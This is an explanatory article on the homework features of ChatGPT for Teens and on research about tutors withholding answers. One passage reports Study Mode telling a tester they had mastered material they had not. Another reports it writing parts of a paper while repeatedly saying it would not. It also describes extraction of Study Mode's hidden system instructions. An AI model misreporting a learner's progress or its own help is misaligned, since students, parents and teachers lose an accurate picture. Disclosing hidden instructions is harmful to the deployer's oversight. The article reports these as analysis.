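# Homework help in ChatGPT for Teens and the case for withholding answers

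## What ChatGPT for Teens is and why it includes homework help

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of defaults that OpenAI applies to its chatbot, ChatGPT, when the company believes a user is between 13 and 17 years old. OpenAI launched it on 18 August 2026. Some of the defaults concern safety and others schoolwork. When a student seems to want an assignment done for them, OpenAI intends ChatGPT to help them work through it with questions and hints instead of giving them a finished answer or essay.

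ChatGPT for Teens uses the same app and model as ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page for the product, *ChatGPT for Teens*, describes it as "the same capable ChatGPT" with extra tools and settings. *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens*, a post by Pedro De Bruyckere (2026) on a blog about educational research, likewise calls it an accumulation of settings and filters. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* calls it a "separate version" of the chatbot, which could give readers the opposite impression. The distinction matters for homework because the model can still write an essay on a set book, and only the added tools and settings make a teenager's experience different from an adult's.

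### Why homework and chatbots clash

A teacher sets twenty equations so that the student practises and the teacher can see who is stuck, not because the teacher needs the solutions. Most requests to a chatbot are different, because the person wants the finished product, such as a cover letter, as soon as possible. Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families on media and technology, draws this contrast in its *Parents' Ultimate Guide to ChatGPT Study Mode*. The group argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to help people finish work quickly, while learning requires slower thinking.

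The group illustrated the point by asking why Harper Lee had Calpurnia, the Finch family's housekeeper in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, sleep on a cot in the kitchen. It put the question to ordinary ChatGPT and to Study Mode, a tutoring setting OpenAI added in 2025. Ordinary ChatGPT gave a full analysis under three headings. When the user asked for a single paragraph with a few typos, so that it would sound like a ninth-grader, ChatGPT wrote that too. A teacher who received that paragraph would learn nothing from it about the student. In Study Mode, the chatbot asked how much of the book the student had read and what the sleeping arrangement might suggest about the town. When asked for the same paragraph with typos, it declined and asked for a sentence or two of the student's own to build on. This was one chosen exchange, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT behaves either way.

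The same chatbot can explain a step in algebra late in the evening, when the student has nobody else to ask. OpenAI wants to keep that use and discourage the other. It acknowledged the difficulty in *Introducing study mode* (2025), which asks how to ensure that ChatGPT helps students really learn and doesn't just give them solutions they can't make sense of.

### Who gets it, and how

OpenAI began the worldwide rollout on launch day and expected to finish it within two weeks, The Next Web reported, except in Australia, where full availability was due on 8 September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts*. The defaults apply on both free and paid personal plans. OpenAI intends ChatGPT for Teens for learning outside the classroom and offers schools and their staff a separate product, ChatGPT for Teachers.

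Users don't sign up for ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI places an account in it if the user has stated an age under 18, an age check has confirmed one, or OpenAI's software estimates one. OpenAI calls this last method age prediction and began using it on consumer plans in January 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the system considers how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds general topics of conversation. When evidence is limited or the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI's policy is to choose the more protective setting.

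An age prediction can override the birth date a user entered at sign-up, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 may still be placed in ChatGPT for Teens. A new estimate may also move an account that has had adult settings for months, and the owner then gets an email and an invitation to verify their age. Adults wrongly placed there can prove their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. OpenAI then stops running predictions on the account.

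OpenAI concedes that age prediction "is not perfect", and The Next Web noted that the company had published no accuracy figures by the time of the launch. An adult mistaken for a teenager is inconvenienced but can correct the error. A 16-year-old mistaken for an adult gets ordinary ChatGPT, with no prompt to stop and study, and has little reason to report the mistake, especially if they want an essay written for them.

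A parent and teenager can link their accounts if both agree. The parent can then manage some settings but can't read the conversations. Teenagers without a linked parent still get the teen experience, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, but have to set any study schedule themselves.

The product's safety measures include limits on content about self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sex, a rule against romantic language and claims to have feelings, break reminders, and alerts to linked parents in some high-risk situations. In Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, testers reported that some of the advertised protections worked and others failed.

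For schoolwork, the launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), lists these features:

- Study Mode teaches through guiding questions, hints and checks of understanding instead of giving the solution at once.
- The homework reminder, which OpenAI calls the "responsible homework reminder", suggests Study Mode when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment.
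- Study Hours are times, chosen by the teenager or a linked parent, when new chats start in Study Mode.
- Quizzes let students practise and test what they know.
- Learning Visualizations show difficult concepts in graphic form.

In October, OpenAI added flashcards, more quizzes and a planner for college applications, as it explained in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*.

### Earlier tutoring modes

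By then, the idea of a chatbot that withholds answers was three years old. Khan Academy, a non-profit that publishes free lessons and exercises online, released a tutor called Khanmigo in a limited pilot on 14 March 2023, according to its *Top AI-in-Education Moments of 2023*. Khanmigo ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, wrote in *Harnessing GPT-4 so that all students benefit*, "Nobody learns anything by being given the answer." Khanmigo would ask questions instead. It would take turns making up a story with a student but would not write it for them. In a video demonstration described in THE Journal's *Khan Academy Pilots GPT-4 Powered Tool Khanmigo for Teachers* (2023), a student asks for the answer to a maths problem, and Khanmigo replies that it is important to learn to solve problems on one's own.

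Khan also wanted the tutor inside the classroom. He cited research suggesting that tutoring helps less when it isn't connected to classwork, and the pilot tied Khanmigo to assignments that teachers were already setting. ChatGPT for Teens works with whatever the student types or uploads, without a teacher's plan to follow.

The large AI companies released their own tutoring modes in 2025. Anthropic was first, in April, with a Learning mode for universities in its chatbot Claude. *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) gives the example of Claude asking "How would you approach this problem?" instead of offering a solution. Anthropic later opened the mode to everyone through a menu of styles, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic takes on OpenAI and Google with new Claude AI features*. OpenAI launched Study Mode on 29 July, and Google followed on 6 August with Guided Learning in its Gemini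 chatbot. Heymans (2025), in *Guided Learning in Gemini*, explained that the mode was for building understanding "instead of just getting answers".

The companies disagreed somewhat about how to get this behaviour from a model. OpenAI ran Study Mode on custom system instructions, which the model receives along with the user's messages. It wrote them with teachers and pedagogy specialists. OpenAI accepted some inconsistency and mistakes so that it could revise the instructions quickly, and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Google had concluded that better prompting was not enough. It fine-tuned a family of models on educational principles, and Heymans attributes Guided Learning to that work.

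But students had to switch on all of the 2025 modes themselves. Guided Learning was a toggle in Gemini's prompt box, according to Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students*. ChatGPT users started Study Mode by picking "Study and learn" from the tools menu, and could turn it off mid-conversation. That suits someone who has already decided to study. OpenAI built Study Mode with college students in mind, and the early testers it quoted were all in college. One described a three-hour session on a technical topic in machine learning. A 14-year-old with a worksheet due in the morning may be less interested in learning, and Common Sense Media warned parents that Study Mode works best for students who want to learn and aren't just trying to finish.

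### From an option to a suggestion

Khan Academy has the longest record of how students respond to a tutor they have to seek out. Its *Learning in the Open*, published in 2026, reports that only around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, told the education news outlet Chalkbeat that for many students the tutor had been "a non-event". In the interview carried in WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he compared it to walking into a class, sitting at the back and waiting for students to ask for help, which some will do but most won't. Chalkbeat has since reported on a study in which middle school students also rarely used Khanmigo when it was optional.

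Khan rejects the conclusion that AI tutoring failed. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he wrote that the first version worked as intended for students who engaged with it, although it changed learning less than many had hoped. He thought an add-on requires too much of students, who must notice that they need help and then know how to ask for it. Khan Academy therefore rebuilt Khanmigo to offer help without being asked and to prompt students to explain their answers. The redesign was due to reach all its partner districts in the summer of 2026.

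OpenAI made a comparable change that August. Until then, teenagers had to know that Study Mode existed, find it in a menu and choose it over the faster alternative. Now ChatGPT suggests it when a student asks for a shortcut. A teenager or a linked parent can also set Study Hours, during which new chats open in Study Mode. Outside those hours, the student can accept or ignore the suggestion.

Study Mode resembles Khanmigo, but a student who ignores Study Mode can still get an essay from ChatGPT. Khanmigo did not offer that option because Khan Academy built it to withhold answers throughout.

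OpenAI's stated aim is that "AI should support learning, not shortcut it". Allison Mishkin, its head of child development, cited research in an interview for *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026), saying that people learn more effectively when they "actively engage and struggle with concepts". OpenAI also presents the product as help for when no teacher is around. It quotes Racquel Gibson, a high school maths teacher in Miami, who says that not every student has someone at home to turn to and thinks AI with the right guardrails can help fill the gap. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since a model suited to homework could, as Ortutay noted, give it more ways into schools.

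These two justifications can conflict. Struggling with a problem helps students who can get through it, perhaps with a parent's help when the hints run out. Students without a parent who can help may need the chatbot to explain the problem outright, and they lose the most if it doesn't.

It is hard to tell from OpenAI's wording how firmly it meant to steer students away from shortcuts. According to the announcement, the reminders "can recognize" an apparent shortcut and redirect the student to Study Mode, while according to the help page they "may suggest" it. OpenAI doesn't promise in either text that ChatGPT will refuse to do the homework if the student declines. Common Sense Media raised this soon after the launch in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asking how easily a teenager could get past the reminder in the same chat and whether a frustrated one could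 log out and ask again.

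## What happens when a teenager asks for an answer

Suppose a 15-year-old has a page of equations due tomorrow. She photographs the worksheet in ChatGPT and types "do these for me". She may see a prompt before the photo uploads, but according to OpenAI's help page, it only encourages her to check for sensitive information.

The product then has to judge whether the teenager is trying to avoid the work. OpenAI's launch announcement didn't explain how it does this. Common Sense Media lists classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories, among the parts of ChatGPT for Teens, and one of them may make the decision. The decision can't be easy, because a student who has solved an equation and wants to check the result may type the same words as one who hasn't started.

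If the request looks like a shortcut, the homework reminder appears and suggests Study Mode. In OpenAI's launch demonstration, ChatGPT asks a teenager how they want to approach an algebra problem, then guides them through it step by step. Common Sense Media noticed in OpenAI's launch pictures that the study tools sometimes let the teenager choose between an answer and guidance, so this choice was part of the design from the first day.

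If the teenager accepts the reminder, the conversation continues in Study Mode. If she ignores it, she stays in ordinary ChatGPT. When Common Sense Media's testers ignored the reminder in the autumn, ChatGPT did the assignment.

### Refusal, default and suggestion

A refusal means the chatbot won't produce the essay or solution, however the student words the request. A default, such as opening a new chat in Study Mode, applies unless the student changes it, while a suggestion applies only if the student accepts it.

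By these definitions, the announcement's "redirect" sounds like a default, because a student who asks for an answer gets something else unless she acts to prevent it. The help page's "may suggest" describes a suggestion that won't always appear. That wording is closer to what testers saw, which was an offer the student could ignore.

Two headlines made stronger claims than the articles below them. The headline of TechRadar's *Not every student has someone at home who can help when they get stuck* described ChatGPT's smartest new feature for teenagers as "refusing to give them what they ask for". The article says the chatbot is "supposed to" recognise a homework request and "steer" the student towards working it out. A year earlier, Axios published *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025), but the article acknowledges that answers were "still readily available" because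 students could switch the mode off.

ChatGPT refuses some requests in Study Mode. In Common Sense Media's *To Kill a Mockingbird* example, it declined to write the student's paragraph. But that refusal applies only while the student stays in Study Mode, so the mode is at most a default for anyone willing to leave it.

### How Study Mode teaches

Study Mode starts by finding out what the student knows. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, it may ask what she already understands, where she got stuck or what step she would try next. She can speed this up by giving her level, the exact topic and any deadline in her first message. Study Mode may also draw on earlier chats if ChatGPT's memory is on. In Weldon's *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Annie, an 11th-grader in Alabama, says that when she used it for Spanish, it began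 with basics such as conjugating verbs to gauge her level before moving on to harder material.

The chatbot then asks guiding questions, an approach OpenAI calls Socratic. It asks the student for the next step and responds to her answer, with a hint if she needs one.

The hints are a form of scaffolding, which in education means temporary help with a step the learner can't yet do alone. The teacher withdraws the help as the learner improves. OpenAI used the word more loosely in 2025, when it described "scaffolded responses" as information organised into easy-to-follow sections, which is closer to good layout than to help that is gradually withdrawn. On its current help page, OpenAI describes explanations that start simple and add detail when the student is ready. It also tells students they can ask for a slower pace or an analogy, so they do much of the adjusting themselves.

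Study Mode also prompts students to reflect on their own thinking, which psychologists call metacognition. A tutor might ask why a student chose a particular step, or how sure she is of the result. Finally, Study Mode checks students' knowledge with open-ended questions or quiz items and gives them feedback.

These checks are only useful if the chatbot acts on the results, and it doesn't always. In Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), a college writing teacher describes trying the mode in several subjects six months before the teen launch. In a few sessions, it implied that the teacher had mastered material when they clearly hadn't. When the teacher prepared for a high school test on photosynthesis, it asked fairly basic questions, such as which molecule absorbs light, and didn't get to the chemical reactions unless asked. Study Mode did better when told to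 slow down and make sure the user understood, but a struggling 14-year-old may not know to ask for that.

### A mode made of instructions

Study Mode comes from system instructions that the user normally doesn't see. These instructions don't change the model itself, whereas training would change it to behave this way without such instructions.

On the day Study Mode launched in July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison obtained what is probably the text of its instructions. He asked ChatGPT for them in several ways and got the same result each time (Willison, 2025). ChatGPT could have made up the instructions, but it would be unlikely to make up the same ones repeatedly. They also match the aims OpenAI had announced, such as active participation and self-reflection.

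The copy he posted as simonw (2025) is about a page long. It tells the model to ask for the student's goals or grade level if it doesn't know them, and to explain things at a 10th-grade level if the student doesn't reply. The model should build on what the student knows, check after a hard part that the student can restate or use the idea, and vary explanations with practice and role-play. It should be brief and never ask more than one question at a time. In a practice quiz, the student gets two tries before the model reveals the answer.

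The instructions state one rule several times, partly in capitals: "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM." When a student asks about a maths or logic problem, including one in a photo, the model must not solve it in its first response. It should talk through the problem one step at a time, waiting for the student to reply after each question.

The instructions forbid solving the problem in the first response but don't specify what to do by the fifth, when a student has made two wrong attempts and is getting annoyed. They also depend on the model following them consistently. When Edutopia's writer asked about calculus, the response was the equivalent of two pages of dense textbook prose, although the 2025 instructions prohibited essay-length responses. OpenAI may have changed the instructions by then, since Willison's copy dates from July 2025 and came from GPT-4o, a much older model than the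 ones ChatGPT uses now.

*TeachLM* (2025), a paper on training language models with data from real lessons, makes a broader case against relying on prompts. It argues that instructions alone are unlikely to capture good tutoring, because someone would have to write down what to do in every situation. The gap at the fifth response is an example of this sort of problem. The paper also reports an informal hand test of the study modes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in which OpenAI's still appeared to give away answers "with minimal prompting". The test was meant only to give a sense of direction, and the paper was promoting training on lesson data as the alternative.

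In the teen launch announcement and on the current Study Mode help page, OpenAI doesn't mention the training it planned in 2025. Study Mode's instructions apply only while the mode is on. When it is off, the same model answers the student's question in the ordinary way.

### One equation, three replies

The equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 can illustrate the difference. The replies below are invented examples, not transcripts.

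A direct answer is "x = 17". The student can copy it onto the worksheet without learning how anyone found it.

A full worked solution adds the steps:

1. Multiply out the bracket: 3x − 12 = 2x + 5.
2. Subtract 2x from both sides: x − 12 = 5.
3. Add 12 to both sides: x = 17.
4. Check by putting 17 into the original equation. The left side is 3 × 13 = 39 and the right side is 34 + 5 = 39.

A student who reads a worked solution carefully may learn the method. She can also copy the solution as easily as a bare answer, and it will look more convincing to her teacher.

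In a guided exchange, ChatGPT first asks what she would do to start. She says she would get rid of the bracket, writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5, and gets x = 9. ChatGPT asks her to put 9 back into the original equation and work out each side, without telling her which line is wrong. She gets 3 × 5 = 15 on the left and 18 + 5 = 23 on the right, so she can see for herself that 9 doesn't work.

She still doesn't know why. ChatGPT hints that 3(x − 4) means three lots of x − 4 and asks what they add up to. She writes out x − 4 three times, gets 3x − 12, and realises she multiplied the x by 3 but not the 4. She redoes the remaining steps and gets 17, and this time both sides come to 39. For reflection, ChatGPT then asks her to explain the mistake in her own words. As a knowledge check, it sets 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4 without hints. If she gets x = 7, she has probably understood how to expand the bracket.

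The opening question matters because students go wrong in different places. Another student might multiply out the bracket correctly and then subtract 12 from 5 instead of adding it, giving x = −7. A hint about brackets wouldn't help him. A worked solution would be the same for both students, and each would have to compare it with their own work to find the error.

Guidance is also slow. The exchange above takes half a dozen messages for one equation, and a worksheet may have twenty equations. Even a student who wants to learn might reasonably prefer guidance on the first two and a quick check of the rest.

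Actual sessions can leave the student less to work out than this one does. When Study Mode asked Edutopia's writer for 0.000084 in scientific notation, the writer deliberately answered 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. Study Mode immediately spotted the error and explained step by step how to get the right answer. The feedback was accurate and useful, but it explained the correction, which the student in the invented exchange had to find.

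### Essays are harder to guide

With an equation, the chatbot can explain the method and withhold the solution. This is harder with an essay because the choice of position, the reasons and the wording are all part of what the teacher wants the student to produce. Almost any concrete help therefore supplies some of the finished work.

For an essay, a chatbot following the Study Mode approach would ask the student what she thinks and why, then what evidence she has and what someone who disagreed might reply. It would comment on her draft without replacing it. Principal Laura Yeager told Weldon that ChatGPT for Teens did something similar when she asked it for a study guide to *Of Mice and Men*. It responded with questions about the relationships among the characters and the meaning of certain events. Yeager approved, although it is fairly ordinary to want a study guide before a test, and some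 students would have found one useful.

Edutopia's trial shows how Study Mode can end up doing some of the student's work. The writer gave it a college assignment asking whether social media is good or bad for society. It said it wouldn't write the paper but would help, and at first it did help by encouraging the writer to pick a side. After the writer chose "bad", it listed common criticisms of social media to choose from, whereas a tutor might have asked the student to come up with some. Then it supplied a thesis sentence with three blanks to fill in.

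The writer later submitted a clumsy opening paragraph that included the sentence "I hate it." Study Mode gave a fair critique, then a polished rewrite as an "example" that a student could paste straight into the essay. The writer concluded that Study Mode had written the paper while repeatedly saying it wouldn't. That slightly overstates what happened, since it had produced one paragraph and a template. But a student could repeat the procedure for every paragraph without any single reply looking like a failed refusal.

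### Study Hours and "Show me the answer"

In July 2026, OpenAI let parents with linked accounts make Study Mode the default for a teenager's new chats, according to an update to *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Study Hours, which came with the August launch, built on this control by adding start and end times and a choice of days.

If a parent schedules Study Mode for five to eight on weekday evenings, a chat the student starts at six opens in Study Mode. OpenAI applies the schedule only to new conversations, so a chat started at four doesn't change. OpenAI also exempts Projects, which are folders of related chats, and GPTs, which are customised versions of the chatbot.

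Even in the new chat, the student can leave Study Mode. Common Sense Media found that the Study Hours schedule works by putting "@study" in front of each message. If the student deletes the prefix once, the rest of that chat goes to ordinary ChatGPT, with no confirmation step. The group calls Study Hours "a default, not a lock" and acknowledges that OpenAI's help page describes it accurately. OpenAI explains on its Study Mode page that users can leave by placing the cursor next to the Study label and pressing Backspace.

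In some workspaces of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for educational institutions, an administrator can require Study Mode for regular conversations, which removes the control for switching it off. Parents can block ChatGPT altogether during scheduled Quiet Hours, but they have no equivalent of the Edu setting, which would keep the chatbot available only as a tutor. A teenager could get around such a setting by unlinking the accounts, which is possible at any time, although the parent then gets a notification, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

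When a student in Study Mode asks for a whole assignment, a pop-up often appears with choices for how to proceed, including "Show me the answer." If she picks that, ChatGPT can complete the work without leaving Study Mode, although Common Sense Media's testers found that it occasionally declined. If she picks something else, it typically guides her through the task. OpenAI doesn't mention the option on its help pages for ChatGPT for Teens or Study Mode, though it acknowledges on the Study Mode page that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer.

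Common Sense Media reports that OpenAI included the option to give teenagers some agency over how they learn. There is a case for this, since a student who has tried and is still stuck needs some way to see the solution. But the pop-up doesn't require her to try first. In the 2025 instructions, a student taking a practice quiz had to make two attempts before seeing the answer, and a similar condition here would preserve most of the agency. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to go further and remove the option whenever Study Mode is on.

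### Quizzes and visualizations

The other study tools are less contentious because students use them to practise rather than to finish an assignment. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company added interactive quizzes on 14 August 2026, four days before the teen launch. A student asks for a quiz on a topic and answers it in the conversation. OpenAI added flashcards on 22 September. ChatGPT can make them from a topic or uploaded notes, and the student marks each card as known or needing more practice. Adults can use both tools too.

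Learning visualizations also began as a feature for everyone. OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (March 2026) introduced interactive graphics for more than 70 concepts, including linear equations and Pythagoras' theorem. The student changes a variable and sees the effect on a graph or formula. A graph for the equation above might plot y = 3(x − 4) and y = 2x + 5 as two lines, which cross where x is 17. This would help explain what solving an equation means, but it would also give the answer away, so a chatbot that is withholding a solution has to keep it out of its graphics as well as its text.

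A graphic can also contain a mistake that a beginner won't notice. Common Sense Media found one in an OpenAI example about the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, temperature and amount. If the temperature and amount stay the same, halving the volume should double the pressure. In OpenAI's example, moving the sliders didn't make the variables affect one another as the law describes.

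### Changes since October 2026

OpenAI appears to have left the homework features largely as they were. On its help page for ChatGPT for Teens, which it updated at the start of December, OpenAI still says that reminders "may suggest" Study Mode and that Study Hours set how eligible new chats start "without blocking access to ChatGPT". The release notes up to 30 October list no change to the reminder, but this is weak evidence because they also omit the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The help pages don't mention "Show me the answer", so it is unclear from them whether OpenAI has kept it.

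OpenAI describes the parental settings inconsistently. On its Study Mode page, it writes that Study Hours "replace" the older setting that made Study Mode the default at all times. Its more recently updated parental controls page lists both settings, each off unless a parent turns it on. Either the older setting has come back or one of the pages is wrong. A parent who finds both could use the older one to cover the whole day, but like Study Hours, it only affects how new chats start.

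The larger change came on 7 October, when OpenAI began moving ordinary chats to a new model, GPT-6, starting with paying users and adding free users from the next day. GPT-6 can answer with diagrams or interactive tools without being asked. Common Sense Media finished testing on 28 September, so its results describe the earlier models. If Study Mode still depends on written instructions, GPT-6 may follow them more or less closely than the earlier models did, even if OpenAI hasn't changed them.

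## What learning research predicts about withholding answers

OpenAI justified Study Mode in its launch announcement by citing research showing that "active retrieval and self-explanation" can give students better understanding and longer-lasting memory "than passive review alone".

That evidence is sound, but it only compares ways of reviewing material a student has already met. A teenager who asks ChatGPT for an answer may be stuck on something she never understood, and psychologists have found that beginners often learn more from a full solution than from hints.

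### Recalling instead of rereading

Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, studied it in undergraduates using two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters.

In their first experiment, 120 students read both passages. They then reread one and, without feedback, wrote down everything they could remember of the other. Students who took the final test five minutes later remembered more of the passage they had reread (81% versus 75%). Those who took it a week later remembered more of the passage they had practised recalling (56% versus 42%).

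In the second experiment, 180 students each worked on one passage over four periods. One group read it in every period, about 14 times in all. Another read it about three times in the first period and tried to recall it in the other three. After five minutes, the group that only read remembered 83% of the passage, compared with 71% for the group that practiced recall. After a week, the figures were 40% and 61%. A third group, which read for three periods and tried to recall the passage once, remembered 56% after a week, so a single attempt at recall brought most of the benefit.

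The students couldn't tell which method was working. At the end of the first session, they rated from 1 to 7 how well they would remember the passage in a week. Those who had only read it were the most confident, averaging 4.8 against 4.0 for those who had recalled it three times, but later remembered the least.

A student who reads through ChatGPT's solution could mistakenly feel she has learned the method, even if she gets the next question right that evening. She would need to take an unassisted test some days later to find out whether she had learned it.

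The benefit extends beyond short passages to lectures. In *Testing improves long-term retention in a simulated classroom setting*, Butler and Roediger showed people three lectures on consecutive days. After one lecture the participants studied a summary, after another they took a multiple-choice test, and after another they took a short-answer test. A month later, they remembered the most from the lecture followed by the short-answer test. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, put the average benefit of testing at half a standard deviation or more, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the top third.

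But students can only practise retrieving what they have already learned. Roediger and Karpicke's students had read the passage several times and could recall about 70% of it on their first attempt. A student who has never understood how to multiply out a bracket can't recall the method, even if a chatbot keeps asking for her next step. The experiments therefore support ChatGPT's quizzes and flashcards, and the knowledge check at the end of a Study Mode session, more strongly than they support withholding a solution at the start.

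### Explaining each step

The other technique OpenAI named, self-explanation, means explaining to yourself why something is true or why a step follows. The psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues described it in 1989, after listening to college students think aloud as they studied worked examples in physics. The students who later solved problems well had explained the steps to themselves more often.

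Good students might just be more likely to explain things, so in 1994 Chi and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether explaining itself helps. They asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each sentence of a text on blood circulation as they read it, and had another 10 read the text twice. Scores rose by 32% among the students who explained and 22% among those who reread. The groups were small, but the second reading made the comparison fairer by giving the control group extra time with the text.

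Neither study involved withholding anything. Chi's physics students had the full solution in front of them, and explaining it seemed to help. A chatbot could show a student all the steps for solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, then ask why 3(x − 4) becomes 3x − 12 and not 3x − 4. So the research on self-explanation is a good reason to ask students questions, but the questions can come after the answer.

OpenAI's phrase for the wider literature, "effective learning techniques", echoes the title of a 2013 review by John Dunlosky and colleagues, which rated ten ways of studying. They rated practice tests and spreading study over time highest, self-explanation moderate, and rereading and highlighting low. These ratings fit OpenAI's claim about passive review. The review didn't rate struggling with a problem while a tutor holds back the solution, so it can't show whether that helps.

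### Failing before the lesson

Research on productive failure comes closer to supporting the case for withholding answers. Manu Kapur, who developed the idea, has students attempt a problem they don't yet know how to solve, then teaches them the method.

In an experiment published in 2012, ninth-graders were learning about variance, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. Some had the lesson first and then practised. Others tried to invent their own measure of spread, without guidance, before the lesson. They came up with many, but none found the standard formula. Both groups later did about equally well on routine calculations, but the students who had tried inventing a measure first did better on questions about what variance means and on unfamiliar problems.

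Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 53 studies of this kind in 2021 and found that students who tried to solve problems before being taught did better than students who were taught first, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. A likely explanation is that students who have tried to invent a measure come to the lesson knowing what the formula has to achieve and where their own attempts fell short.

In all of this research, students are eventually taught the solution, often in a lesson that the teacher builds around their failed attempts. A teenager who struggles with a chatbot's hints until bedtime and gives up never gets that lesson. The students in this research also gained more in understanding than in routine skill, which is mostly what a page of twenty similar equations practices. Productive failure is a good argument for making students try a problem before they see the solution, but not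 for withholding the solution once they have tried.

### Why beginners often learn more from solutions

In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper published five experiments on how people learn algebra. They suspected that solving problems was a poor way for beginners to start. Skilled solvers have stored many patterns that help them recognise types of equation. A beginner who doesn't recognise the type has to search for a move that brings the answer closer, which leaves her little attention for the pattern that would let her recognise the next one.

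Sweller and Cooper therefore had some students study worked examples, each followed by a similar problem to solve, while others solved all the problems themselves. Both groups studied for the same amount of time. According to Matuschak's notes on *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*, the students who had studied examples later solved similar problems in about half the time and made a fifth as many errors.

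The advantage disappeared when the test problems differed even modestly from the examples. A student who has studied the solution to 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 might solve 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4 quickly but go wrong with 7 − 2(x + 1) = x, where the bracket is multiplied by a negative number. Worked examples gave students a quick and reliable start on one type of problem, but students would still have needed practice with others.

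It also matters that the students in the experiment had to solve a similar problem straight after seeing the examples, so they studied them carefully. Someone copying ChatGPT's solution onto a worksheet has no such reason to read it closely.

The advantage of worked examples shrinks as students improve and eventually turns into a disadvantage. Kalyuga and colleagues showed this in 2001 with apprentices in mechanical trades, some of whom studied worked examples while others solved problems. While the apprentices were inexperienced, those who studied examples did better on later tests and found the work less mentally demanding. Once they had more experience, those who solved problems did better. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. An advanced student doesn't need the explanation a beginner needs, but she still has to read it and match it against what she already knows.

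In 2025, Tetzlaff and colleagues pooled 60 studies, with almost 6,000 participants, on how students' prior knowledge affects how much support helps them learn. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports that students with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support, by about 0.51 standard deviations, while students with a lot of prior knowledge learned more from teaching with little support, by about 0.43. A rule that treats all students alike will therefore be wrong for many of them.

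This may apply less to a teenager's homework, because the effect was strongest in higher education. The effect was also smaller in languages and the humanities than in other subjects, so the case for showing beginners a solution is better established for solving equations than for writing essays.

The pooled studies also don't show directly that Study Mode gives beginners too little help. Hints and guiding questions are a form of support, and a beginner working with a good tutor gets much more of it than one left alone with a textbook problem. The reversal also doesn't appear in every experiment. In one comparison of four kinds of teaching material, worked examples took students the least time and effort, but no material suited one level of prior knowledge more than another. Saving time still matters for homework, because a student who finishes one topic sooner can practise another.

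### The assistance dilemma

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the name "assistance dilemma" to the question of when a tutor should give help and when it should withhold it. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a page from a US research centre for the science of learning, describes how students given too little help may flounder, get frustrated and waste time, while those given too much may stop engaging or fail to form lasting memories. Koedinger and Aleven considered the dilemma a fundamental open problem and wanted experiments to establish under which conditions each choice works better.

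A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. The values here are invented. Suppose that solving a problem after a hint is worth 1 unit of learning, studying a worked solution is worth 0.6, and staying stuck is worth 0.1. Let p be the chance that the student succeeds after the hint. The expected value of withholding the solution is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9p.

The expected learning from a hint is greater than the 0.6 from reading the solution only if p, the student's chance of succeeding, is greater than 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%. A student with an 80% chance can expect 0.82 from a hint, so the tutor should hold back the solution. A student with a 30% chance can expect only 0.37 and would learn more from reading the solution.

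The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Withholding is better if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|
| The values above | 56% |
| A student who is still stuck then gets the solution, which is worth 0.5 because of the lost time | 20% |
| Half of students copy the solution without studying it, so it is worth 0.35 on average | 28% |
| The student already knows the topic well, so a solution teaches her only 0.3 | 22% |

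With the values in the second row, a tutor can ask almost any student for an attempt, because a failed attempt does little harm when the solution follows. Productive failure works roughly this way, which suggests that much of the harm in withholding comes from never providing the solution. The third row contains the strongest argument for OpenAI's approach. Worked examples helped in experiments where students studied them, but a tired teenager with a deadline may not study them.

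In practice, a tutor doesn't know p, so it has to estimate the student's chances on each topic from what she writes and revise the estimate as she works. Study Mode's opening questions help it do this. But the mode can overestimate a student, as it did in Edutopia's trial. When that happens, the tutor withholds help from someone who can't do without it.

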